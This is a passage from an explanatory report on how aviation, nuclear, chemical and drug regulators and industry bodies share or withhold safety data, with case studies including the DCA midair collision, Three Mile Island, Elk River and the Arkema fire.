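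The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac, close to the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. A helicopter flying at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it drifted over the river. The controller was relying on the helicopter's crew to see and avoid the jet, and the crew twice told him they had it in sight. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the crew had missed parts of two radio messages, including the instruction to pass behind the jet.

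The danger was already visible in the data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the 15,214 were probably not near misses, because the rules allowed a pilot who could see the other aircraft to keep clear of it by sight. The counts do not show how often this happened.

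Homendy announced the figure in March 2025 and said it came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time" (FlightGlobal). According to the final report, the counts came from radar. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the NTSB's safety data group, notes that initial and later estimates had conflicted. The correction matters because radar counts do not depend on people choosing to report incidents.

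Voluntary reports gave much weaker evidence of the danger. Pilots filed 16,116 action-program reports about the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, and only 85 of them described close calls between airplanes and helicopters. NASA's public database contained 33 such reports going back to 1988. But some of these described conditions also present on the night of the crash, such as helicopters flying too high and one controller handling both helicopters and airliners.

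No organisation put this evidence together, for different reasons:

- **PSA** could see its own pilots' reports and the pooled collision warnings, but not the radar counts. It had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport.
- **The Army** did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data, and it did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. An Army official testified that the Defense Department had declined to fund such a program. The Army was therefore unaware that its helicopters routinely flew above the route's height limit.
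- **ASIAS** had access to the radar counts but did not actively monitor them. It had noticed some risk further from the airport, where resolution advisories still worked. Closer in, pilots could receive only a milder alert, and about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save those alerts for analysis.
- **The FAA's air traffic branch** had access to most of the data and still missed the risk. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not classify any of the 874 as a near midair collision. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend.

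The helicopter operators often did not know they were involved. A helicopter without a collision-avoidance system receives no alert when it sets one off in an airliner, so its pilot may never learn of the event. The operator cannot learn of it from pooled totals either, because they do not identify the helicopter. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had triggered such alerts. The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in these events. To do that, the FAA would have to keep identities long enough to contact the operators.

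Better sharing might still not have prevented the crash, because the FAA had already received a warning and a proposed remedy. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that section of the route. The FAA did neither, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation from senior managers. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

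This kind of inaction can also discourage future reports. Antonio Cortés, a safety consultant quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, thinks the most important factor in whether people file a report is often whether they believe it will lead to action. A former air traffic specialist at the Washington tower told investigators that managers had discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad" and that she had faced retaliation for raising concerns.

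The NTSB listed a lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. It gave more weight to where the FAA had placed the route, and to the agency's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. The collision is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to use data than to collect or pool it.

### Whether outsiders should see the data

An independent analyst might have noticed what the FAA missed, but ASIAS does not let outsiders examine its proprietary records. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB may request information only about specific airline accidents. The ASIAS executive board must approve each request and the publication of anything the NTSB receives. The NTSB therefore could not have used the agreement to look for a collision risk at Washington before an accident. The FAA also kept a public database of near midair collisions, but stopped adding to it in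 2021 because of a software change.

The secrecy is more troubling because the FAA both supports ASIAS and runs air traffic control. At Washington, the evidence pointed to a problem with a route the FAA had approved. An agency in that position might be slow to look for such evidence or to publicise it, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has been.

The main argument for restricting access is that airlines and crews would stop contributing if outsiders could see the data. Voss observes that in many countries the law requires regulators to prosecute every violation they learn about, which discourages airlines from sharing everything they know. US law gives regulators more discretion, and he credits this and the technology behind ASIAS for 43 airlines' willingness to share data by 2012. Airlines might also hold back if journalists or injured passengers' lawyers could search their records,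 though Voss's argument is only about prosecution. He expected trust to be harder to build across borders, where dozens of regulators and airlines would have to cooperate. Europe's equivalent, Data4Safety, had only 12 founding members in 2022, though many more have since joined, and SKYbrary gave 2026 as the year it was expected to become operational.

This reply is persuasive for crew reports and recorder data, which airlines can stop sending. Even for these sources, it does not justify keeping everything secret. NASA has published de-identified reports for decades, and pilots still submit them. But airlines, unlike pilots, also worry that a public comparison could drive away customers. Removing an airline's name may do little to hide its identity if it is the only one flying a particular route.

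The reply does not apply to radar data, because the FAA collects it directly and airlines cannot withhold it. Outsiders can already buy some of the position data that aircraft broadcast, but the Army helicopter was not broadcasting this data on the night of the crash, though radar could still track it. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. The FAA could build this database from radar data without using pilots' reports. It would need to explain the figures carefully, because even if the total were large, most of the encounters might be between pilots who could see each other and were keeping a lawful distance.

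## Nuclear operators and confidential peer evaluation

In confidential peer evaluation, experts from other power companies visit a nuclear plant, watch its crews at work and judge it by name. Chief executives from across the industry then hear how the plant ranks, but the public does not. US airlines, by contrast, pool data so that they can learn from a rival's mistake without knowing which rival made it. Nuclear operators need the names to identify companies that run their plants badly and press them to improve.

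### The warning from Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The water level in one tank was rising even though the system as a whole was losing water, and the operators relied on that level and cut back the emergency pumps. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

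Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The accident there on March 28, 1979, began almost exactly as the earlier one had, according to the introduction to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a first-hand account by the Davis-Besse shift supervisor. This time the leak lasted more than two hours. The operators again cut back the pumps, and the core suffered severe damage.

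Several people had seen the danger. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer had asked for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident. His warning "fell between the cracks", although heeding it could have prevented the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, raised a similar concern, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, but the company had not told its customers. An official at the NRC, the federal regulator, had also pointed out the mistake operators were likely to make, but the NRC had not alerted the utilities either.

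The commission blamed poor communication within and between the organisations, not a wish to protect trade secrets. It also found that the analysts who screened reports from other plants for Three Mile Island had no nuclear background, and that reports could then take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. Even if Babcock & Wilcox had sent the Davis-Besse warning, it might not have reached the people who needed it.

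### How the institute evaluates a plant

The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards and to collect and circulate lessons from every plant. The utilities were already planning the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in December 1979 and whose reports were later at issue in the *Critical Mass* case. The industry's *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* listed INPO's intended tasks, which included setting benchmarks, evaluating plants independently and exchanging experience.

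An evaluation team combines INPO staff with people on loan from other operators. The team compares the plant with standards that go beyond the NRC's minimum requirements. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in front of the plant's managers and scores the plant from 1, the best, to 4, which indicates significant operational problems. By 2010 INPO had carried out nearly 1,200 evaluations, or about one every two years at each plant, and more than 13,000 industry employees had served on its teams. These employees are supposed to bring good ideas back to their own companies, so the system spreads some operating know-how as well as safety information.

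INPO also studies accidents and near misses and sends reports on the significant ones to all its members. Its different products reach different readers:

| Information | Form | Who can see it | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation report | Detailed findings about a named plant | The company that runs the plant, and the NRC for review | Correcting faults |
| Score | A number for a named plant | The company, other chief executives and the industry's insurer | Pressing weak plants and setting premiums |
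| Event report | Lessons, usually without the plant's name | Member companies and the NRC | Preventing a repeat |

INPO originally sent every evaluation report to the whole industry. A group of senior executives led by Lee Sillin reviewed INPO's work in the mid-1980s, after it became clear that some companies were ignoring its findings. INPO then adopted tougher language and numerical scores, but sent each report only to the company evaluated. A chief executive can therefore know that a rival's plant ranks near the bottom without seeing the full report on its problems.

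INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. It relies on other kinds of pressure. Every year, in a closed session, it shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's scores when it sets premiums. INPO can also bypass a plant manager and go to the company's chief executive or board. The NRC, which can shut a plant, accepts some INPO programs as a way of meeting its own requirements.

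### Why operators police one another

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why companies submitted to this. It starts from the claim that an accident at one plant threatens every plant, and Three Mile Island is good evidence for that. In the years after the accident, utilities cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built reactors, including many owned by companies with no connection to it. Some of those projects would have failed anyway, because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. But few executives could have believed that the public would blame only the company responsible for the next accident.

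If that is right, every operator gains when the worst plant improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident would cost each of 50 operators $1 billion, and that a $10 million program would cut one plant's yearly risk of an accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The program would be worth $1 million a year to each operator and $50 million a year to all 50. No operator would pay for it alone, but all would be better off if they shared the cost. INPO's members share such costs through their dues. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the 104 US reactors, and most of it came from members and other participants.

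The operators also have to recognise a bad plant and get it to improve. INPO's evaluations are meant to identify the problems, and the ranking, the insurer and the appeals to company boards are meant to press the plant's owner to fix them. These methods work better in an industry whose members have little to lose by helping one another. In 1979 most US utilities sold electricity in protected territories, so a better-run plant in another state took few of their customers.

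Devanney, a critic of US nuclear regulation, emphasises a more specific financial motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. On this view, operators supervise one another because they would share the cost of an accident. This fits with Rees's argument, since the Act makes the operators' shared fate a matter of law. An industry hoping to copy INPO may have a weaker reason to supervise its members if they share only a reputation and not the cost of accidents. Rees also noted that operators wanted to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC. US operators have faced all of these pressures at once, so their experience can't show which of them was necessary.

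According to INPO, a typical US plant in the early 1980s generated 63% of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power, and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010, the typical plant generated more than 91% and had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about one-sixth of its earlier level. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, because it trained people and spread practices that bear directly on these measures. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial incentive to keep plants running without interruption. INPO's effect is hard to separate from these other causes because every US operator belonged to it, leaving no group of non-members to compare.

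### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse again

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. Rees describes how INPO pressed for new management at the plant. The chief executive and the president of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, both left in 1988.

This is evidence that peers can do more than embarrass a weak operator, since a company that resisted INPO risked its executives' jobs. But INPO had existed for more than seven years by the time of the shutdown, and its evaluations had not fixed the plant's problems. The NRC shut the plant down, and the owner then had to pay for replacement power while the reactors were idle, which must have made the board more willing to listen. Peach Bottom supports Rees's claim that peers will press a laggard, but it also suggests that they may need a regulator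 with legal power to make the pressure work.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that boric acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. The corrosion had been growing for years. Since INPO evaluated plants about every two years, its teams had probably visited during that time, but neither they nor the NRC's inspectors stopped it. The NRC, Congress's auditors and the plant's operator all reviewed the case and concluded that the damage was preventable.

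The other operators had a strong reason to care, because a burst reactor lid could have done the industry as much harm as Three Mile Island. But nobody outside the plant recognised how bad its condition was, and operators who share the consequences of an accident will press a poor performer to improve only if they have identified it. Visiting experts may also miss a problem because they are used to something similar at their own plants.

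In 2004 senators asked the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, why the agency did not regulate safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that determine how seriously a plant's staff take safety. Diaz replied that this would draw the NRC into managing the plants, and he pointed to separate work by INPO. An industry group and INPO's staff produced INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, and INPO gave safety culture more weight in its evaluations. This was a sensible response to Davis-Besse, but it left much of the job of judging how managers treat safety to INPO, whose evaluations are secret.

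### Peer evaluation across borders

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 showed that an accident at one plant could also harm operators in other countries. In May 1989, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members now run about 460 reactors in more than 30 countries and areas. WANO does much the same work as INPO, including peer reviews and the exchange of event reports. INPO represents the US industry in WANO and works closely with its regional centre in Atlanta.

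Unlike INPO, WANO has no single regulator backing it and no insurer that covers all its members. Its progress was slow. It carried out its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, but did not require members to undergo reviews until 2006. By 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one.

That included Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt in March 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well people operated their plants, and much less on whether the plants could survive such an event. A plant could do well in a review even if its sea wall was too low. After the accident, WANO extended its work to emergency preparedness, severe accident management and some aspects of plant design, and set out to review every plant at least once every four years. It later identified 12 projects to carry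 out at plants worldwide. These changes were broader than a rule to share more reports because operators had been sharing information about too narrow a set of dangers.

### Should the scores be public?

INPO's secrecy has had critics inside and outside the industry. Sillin's group recommended that INPO publish the number of plants above and below its standard of acceptable performance, and name both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. This was the only one of the group's recommendations the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also called for publicly identifying chronic poor performers and threatening them with the loss of their insurance.

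If INPO's reports were published, customers, investors and neighbours would also press weak plants to improve, and outsiders could check whether INPO and the NRC were doing their jobs. In 1993 the Critical Mass Energy Project, which had recently lost its court case over INPO's reports, compared some of the secret reports with the NRC's public ones. It found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. INPO looks for departures from excellence while the NRC looks for violations of its rules, so the comparison doesn't prove that the NRC was negligent. But residents who read only the NRC's reports would have got too favourable a picture of their plant.

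Secrecy can also reduce what the regulator publishes. GAO found that the NRC had occasionally not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In those cases, the public learned less than it would have without INPO. Walsh, co-chair of a group that wanted to close the Nine Mile One reactor in New York, complained to the NRC that an industry body had become the industry's watchdog and had removed the public scrutiny that the law guaranteed.

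INPO replies with the argument about frankness from the court case, and it has some experience to support it. It found that discussions became more open after it stopped sending each plant's report to the rest of the industry. If staff were guarded when other engineers could read the reports, they would presumably be more guarded if newspapers could. Ellis, a former INPO chief, lists confidentiality alongside tough language and numerical grades as a means of holding plants to account, which suggests that evaluators can be harsher in private. But this evidence comes from INPO itself, and it introduced the scores, the tougher language and the restriction on reports in the same overhaul, so it is hard to say how much each achieved.

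INPO's argument is stronger for the full reports, which contain what people said about their colleagues and managers, than for the scores. Publishing a plant's score might still lead managers to argue with evaluators over every mark, or evaluators to avoid giving a 4. But INPO's argument includes no reason why staff would be less frank if only the number of plants in each category were published, since that would reveal no one's remarks and name no plant. Companies can also release their own results, as the owner of the Columbia plant in Washington State did in 2010 after the plant scored badly. And the NRC could publish its own notice whenever INPO circulates a serious warning, without quoting INPO.

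The NRC already publishes inspection findings and performance measures for each plant, colour-coded from green (least serious) to red (most serious). But these ratings distinguish poorly between plants. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1% of the performance measures were worse than green. INPO designed its scores to separate good plants from mediocre ones, so publishing them would be more useful to the public but also more embarrassing for operators.

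### INPO since 2025

Every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO. In January 2026, INPO had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Its chief executive, Robert Willard, said at an NRC conference in March that it had moved from visiting plants every couple of years to monitoring them continuously (NRC, 2026, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*). He said INPO now told members what it thought of their performance more openly than ever, and was much more transparent with the NRC than it had been 13 years earlier. A senior NRC official added that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's performance declining before the NRC did.

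INPO's greater openness with its members and the NRC does not necessarily extend to the public. INPO and the NRC do write some public documents together, including the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which other countries' regulators examine. But the NRC is preparing to inspect less. An NRC staff paper proposes streamlining reactor oversight, partly in response to an executive order that told the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens". At the March conference, the head of the industry's trade association argued that plants' own checks and INPO's evaluations would remain strong where the NRC cut back. If INPO does take on more of the work, the public will be unable to see a larger share of nuclear oversight. Peach Bottom also gives some reason to doubt that peer pressure would work as well with a less active regulator.

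New companies pose a more direct problem. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reported in 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. The other eight may see little reason to pay for a system built around large, established plants, and some of their designs could do less damage in an accident. But if one of them had a serious accident, the public might well blame nuclear power as a whole, which would hurt established operators even though they do not inspect these companies and cannot rank them.

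## Chemical plants and disclosure duties with trade-secret exceptions

US chemical law mostly bases disclosure duties on the type of information. A company may keep a product's formula secret, but it must disclose how the product can harm people. Removing the company's name, as airlines do when they pool data, would not protect a formula, because a rival could use it without knowing whose it was.

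The division works best for finished products. A warning that a solvent burns skin and catches fire easily reveals little about how to make it. Inside a plant, however, the same fact can be both safety information and know-how. Operators need to know the temperature at which a reaction runs out of control, but a rival could use it to learn something about how the company runs the reaction. Three US rules deal with this problem for different readers: plant workers, people who handle the product, and the public.

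### What people inside the plant can see

The process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, covers plants that hold large amounts of especially dangerous chemicals. The threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 250 pounds for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal in India in 1984. According to the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a continuously updated but unofficial online text of the rule, each plant must compile written safety information before it analyses its hazards. This information must include the chemistry of the process, the design of the relief system, and the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and composition. The rule treats all of these details as safety information, even though a competitor would want many of them.

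Under 29 CFR 1910.119(p), part of OSHA's process safety management rule, a company must give the people who do its safety work all the information they need, even if it is a trade secret. This covers people who compile the safety information, help with the hazard analysis, write operating procedures, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies or audit compliance. The company can require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Other employees and their representatives can also see trade secrets in the hazard analysis and other required documents, but they must follow the request procedure in OSHA's hazard communication rule.

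The clause adopts only the first 12 paragraphs of that procedure. Under the 13th, nothing in the procedure requires a company to disclose secret process information. If the clause had adopted that paragraph too, workers could have lost access to many of the secrets that matter most in a chemical plant. That is probably why OSHA left it out.

The access clause gives competitors and neighbours no information. A company must start investigating any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release within 48 hours, and it must review the report with the workers whose jobs are affected. It does not have to send the report to other companies' plants. In the earlier example, a relief valve stuck because a solvent mixture had swollen its seal. The company's own engineers could learn the exact mixture, but engineers at another company with the same valve might never hear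 about the fault.

### What people who handle the product can see

The hazard communication rule, 29 CFR 1910.1200, covers chemicals that leave the plant. The maker has to supply a safety data sheet, which lists the ingredients and hazards and explains how to handle the product. Because competitors can read the sheet as easily as customers can, paragraph (i) lets the maker leave out an ingredient's name, its exact concentration, or both. In return, according to the copy of the current rule published by ILPI, a chemical safety company, the maker must:

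- be able to support its claim that the information is a trade secret;
- still describe the ingredient's properties and effects;
- state on the sheet that it is withholding something;
- give the secret information to health professionals, workers and their representatives when the rule entitles them to it.

Before 2024, a company could leave a secret concentration off the safety data sheet. The revised rule requires a range instead, according to the comparison of the old and new texts in Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024). There are 13 standard ranges, and the company has to use the narrowest one that fits. An ingredient that makes up 12% of a mixture falls within both the 7–13% and 10–30% ranges, so the sheet must give 7–13%. This tells workers roughly how much of the ingredient they are handling without revealing the exact amount to competitors. But makers of mixtures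 can follow the old rule until November 2027, when they must comply with the new one.

If the treating clinician decides that there is a medical emergency and that a chemical's name or concentration is needed for treatment, the company has to disclose it immediately, even if it claims the information as a trade secret. The company can ask for a confidentiality agreement only once circumstances permit. NOAA's *Chemical Hazard Communication Summary*, a training guide from a federal science agency, stresses that the clinician decides, using professional judgement, whether an emergency exists. The company therefore can't delay treatment by arguing that the patient isn't sick enough.

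Without an emergency, the request takes much longer:

1. A health professional, worker or representative writes to the company, describes a health need, such as choosing protective equipment, and explains why information about the chemical's effects would not be enough.
2. The person agrees in writing to use the secret only for that need.
3. If the company refuses, it must reply within 30 days with evidence that the information is a trade secret, and explain how other information could meet the need.
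4. The person can take the refusal to OSHA, which can cite the company if the need is genuine and the secret would be safe. The company can then contest the citation before a review commission.

The original rule reserved this access for health professionals, and OSHA (1985) issued an interim rule on workers' access after a court sent the matter back to the agency. OSHA's 2012 text also stopped companies from demanding a penalty bond, which a worker might not have been able to afford. But a worker still has to explain why a chemical's name is essential before he knows what the chemical is. A union with its own toxicologist can probably do this, but an employee at a small workshop may not try.

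### What the public can see

Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, generally stops the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from releasing confidential commercial information that companies give it. But it does not protect health and safety studies of chemicals that are on the market or subject to the Act's testing or notification requirements. If someone requests such a study under the Freedom of Information Act, the EPA cannot use Exemption 4 to refuse.

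Congress thus put the public's interest in safety studies ahead of the company's interest in keeping them from rivals, a choice the D.C. Circuit would not make for drug records in 1999. Not all companies have accepted this. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) argue that the studies are expensive and that access to them should reflect their owners' intellectual property.

The exception for studies does not authorise the EPA to release information that discloses how a company makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of a mixture. This limit has led to a long dispute over the names of chemicals. An article in the Chemical Regulation Reporter (2018) argues that Congress meant to protect secret chemical identities in these studies, and that the public can evaluate a study without them. Someone who only wants to check a study's methods may not need the name, but a resident who reads that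 an unnamed substance damaged rats' livers can't find out whether it is in her water. The wording also counts against a general right to hide names, because it protects formulas only if they disclose a process or a mixture's proportions. A name can do this, for instance by revealing an unusual starting material, but many names will not.

The Act also has rules meant to limit excessive claims of secrecy. A company must state that it has a reasonable basis to expect that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. This standard resembles the test that the Supreme Court removed from Exemption 4 in 2019. A company that hides a chemical's identity must also supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as practicable. Most protection lasts ten years, and a company can renew it any number of times if it justifies its claim again each time. The ten-year limit does not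 apply to process details or the full composition of mixtures, which generally stay protected for as long as they qualify.

Since 2016 the Act has also had an emergency clause wider than OSHA's, covering first responders, poison centres, and public health and environmental officials as well as doctors and nurses. The EPA must also disclose protected information if it decides disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, and it may not weigh the cost to the company.

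| Rule | What a company can keep back | From whom | Who can still obtain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process safety | Secret details of the process | People outside the plant | Safety staff, and other workers on request |
| Hazard communication | An ingredient's name and exact concentration | Readers of the safety data sheet | Treating clinicians at once in an emergency; health professionals and workers on written request; OSHA |
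| Toxic substances, section 14 | Process details, a mixture's proportions and some chemical names | The public | Officials, clinicians and first responders who meet set conditions |

### Voluntary sharing after Bhopal

None of these rules requires a company to tell competitors about its near misses. The industry's main attempt to fill this gap is the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a membership organisation for companies that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) set up in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster. At Bhopal, water got into a storage tank of methyl isocyanate, and the resulting gas release killed more than 3,000 people and injured over 100,000, by the count in CCPS (2026). CCPS is best known for its technical guidelines, but it also runs the Process Safety Incident Database, which grew out of Exxon's internal system. Vaughan and Kelly, in *CCPS Process Safety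 Incident Database (PSID)*, say the database's purpose is to collect incidents with "high learning value" and let contributing companies look for trends.

Only CCPS member companies can join PSID, and AIChE's *Participation in PSID* (2024) excludes government and regulatory bodies. An administrator at the company has to approve each report before it enters the database. The system then replaces the company's name and address with an incident number, and normally keeps no record of who sent the report. A database administrator also checks the entry and can return it with questions, according to CCPS's *PSID Overview*.

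The remaining information describes the failure. AIChE's *PSID Database Features* lists fields such as the equipment involved, the phase of operation, the event that started the incident and the financial loss. In the older version of the database, companies could choose whether to give the year and the state or province. This was sensible, since a large explosion in a known state and year would be easy to identify from news reports. But anonymity also makes it harder for an engineer at another company to ask for details she may need, such as exactly which solvent swelled the seal.

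Members may use the database's information only inside their own companies, and CCPS's *Project Scope* forbids them to discuss it with others without written approval. The *Project Scope* also asks each company to submit at least one incident a year. This discourages free riding a little, but a company could submit a harmless incident and withhold an embarrassing one.

There is little evidence that companies use the database much. *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now*, an undated Powder & Bulk Solids article, reported that the database held more than 830 incidents from more than two decades, or around 40 a year. That is about what 40 companies would produce if each sent in the minimum. A small collection of well-chosen incidents could still be valuable, because one good account of a runaway reaction might prevent another. AIChE's *PSID Benefits* (2024) lists ways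 the database can improve hazard assessments and help executives decide where to spend money. These benefits are plausible, but AIChE runs the database, and the list doesn't measure how many accidents it has prevented. The secrecy rules also make it hard for outsiders to measure the database's effect.

CCPS has less influence over a badly run plant than the nuclear industry's INPO does. The CCPS database doesn't show members which of them has the worst record, so they can't use it to press that company to improve. The public learns more from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a small federal agency that investigates serious chemical accidents and publishes detailed reports that name the companies. The board cannot fine anyone, and it investigates only a few accidents a year.

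### The Elk River spill

On January 9, 2014, a corroded tank owned by Freedom Industries leaked about 10,000 gallons of a coal-cleaning chemical into the Elk River in West Virginia. The leak was about a mile and a half upstream of the intake for the region's drinking water. Officials told about 300,000 people not to drink, cook with or wash in the water.

Freedom identified the main ingredient, MCHM, on the first day. It did not tell officials until January 21 that the tank had also contained a smaller amount of a second product, known as PPH, and it at first withheld that product's exact identity as proprietary. By then officials had judged the water safe without knowing everything that had gone into it. They had lifted the ban, and residents had started using the water again. Federal health officials soon concluded that PPH was unlikely to add to the danger.

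OSHA's emergency override would have been of limited use here because it helps clinicians who are treating a patient, and the people who most needed the information were running a water system and advising a city. Two years later, Congress added a clause for health and environmental officials to the toxic substances law, but it covers only information that the EPA holds. It would not require a company to tell a state what was in a leaking tank if the company had never reported the blend to the EPA.

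Missing data and poor preparation were larger problems than secrecy. The CSB found that little was known about how MCHM affects people, especially when they inhale it or absorb it through the skin. The toxic substances law of 1976 had let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. A rule that protects the formula but requires disclosure of the hazard works only if somebody has measured the hazard, and MCHM's safety data sheet had many gaps. Freedom had also listed the chemical in its yearly inventory for state and local emergency officials. Neither the officials nor the water company had used that information to prepare for a leak, much as the FAA had not acted on its radar data about Washington's airport. West Virginia responded with a law that required owners to register tanks like Freedom's and water utilities to plan for contamination upstream.

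### The Arkema fire

The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, some of which decompose and catch fire unless they are kept cold. In August 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey cut off the plant's power and disabled its backup generators. Workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but some trailers lost refrigeration as the water rose. Three trailers burned over two days, and the authorities then burned the other six. The CSB reported in 2018 that 21 people had sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, many of them emergency responders who had driven through smoke on a nearby highway. More than 200 residents had to stay away from their homes for about a week.

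During the emergency, Arkema warned the public that the peroxides would probably burn, but at first declined to release its full chemical inventory, citing security. It later published a list of the chemicals on the site. Texans could not rely on the state for this information either, because the state attorney general had decided in 2014 that agencies could withhold such inventories on security grounds.

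The most useful warning came from Arkema's own insurer, which had pointed out the risk of flooding about a year earlier, but the CSB found that employees at the plant appeared not to know about it. Publishing the plant's inventory would not have kept the peroxides cold. The board asked CCPS to write guidance on extreme weather for the whole industry, which could be done without disclosing any company's formulas.

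Better public information could have helped responders and residents after the refrigeration failed, because they needed to know what was burning and what the smoke might do to them. Even the EPA's risk management rule, which requires plants to plan for accidents that could hurt their neighbours, did not include the organic peroxides in its list of chemicals. The plant's risk plan dealt with other substances on the site.

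### Public access to plant risk data

Nearly 12,000 US plants file these risk management plans with the EPA. A plan covers the plant's dangerous chemicals, its recent accidents and what would happen in a worst-case release. Congress restricted access to the worst-case scenarios in 1999, after security officials warned that a searchable national collection on the internet would help terrorists choose targets. People could still read a few plans at a time in federal reading rooms.

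The EPA widened access in 2024. A new rule gave people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant the right to ask the plant for information about its chemicals and accidents. The agency also put a searchable tool online with data from the plans, excluding the restricted scenarios. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule, and in April it took the tool down, as industry groups had requested. In early 2026 it proposed loosening the rule, including its provisions on what plants tell their neighbours. The reading rooms remain, but they are of little use to someone who lives hours away or needs an answer during a fire.

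The companies' argument here is about security. Keeping formulas secret while disclosing hazards doesn't address it, because an attacker wants the hazard information, not the formulas. He wants to know which plant holds the most chlorine and how many people live downwind, and so do the neighbours. A national database makes it easier to compare targets than separate requests do.

Residents and campaigners reply that accidents are far more common than attacks on chemical plants, and that people need the information to plan an escape, choose a school or press a company to store less. Secrecy also weakens the pressure on companies and officials to fix dangers they already know about. Taking the tool down achieves less than it seems to, because campaigners had already obtained much of the data through the Freedom of Information Act and republished it.

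The security argument is most convincing for worst-case scenarios and details such as the position of tanks and valves. It is much weaker for the name of a chemical or a list of past accidents, which give an attacker little help and are often already public. The right to request information about plants within six miles was a reasonable compromise, because it let neighbours learn about the plant near them without giving everyone a national ranking of plants. An attacker could still have pretended to be a neighbour, but would have had to ask one plant at a time. If the EPA removes that right as well as the online tool, residents will depend mainly on reading rooms, local officials and whatever the company chooses to tell them.

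## Drugs and medical devices and the redaction of adverse-event reports

US makers of drugs and medical devices have to tell the FDA about adverse events, meaning harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details from the reports and publishes the rest. The published reports name the company and product but not the patient, doctor or hospital. By contrast, airlines and chemical companies send incident reports to a pool partly because it hides which company each report came from.

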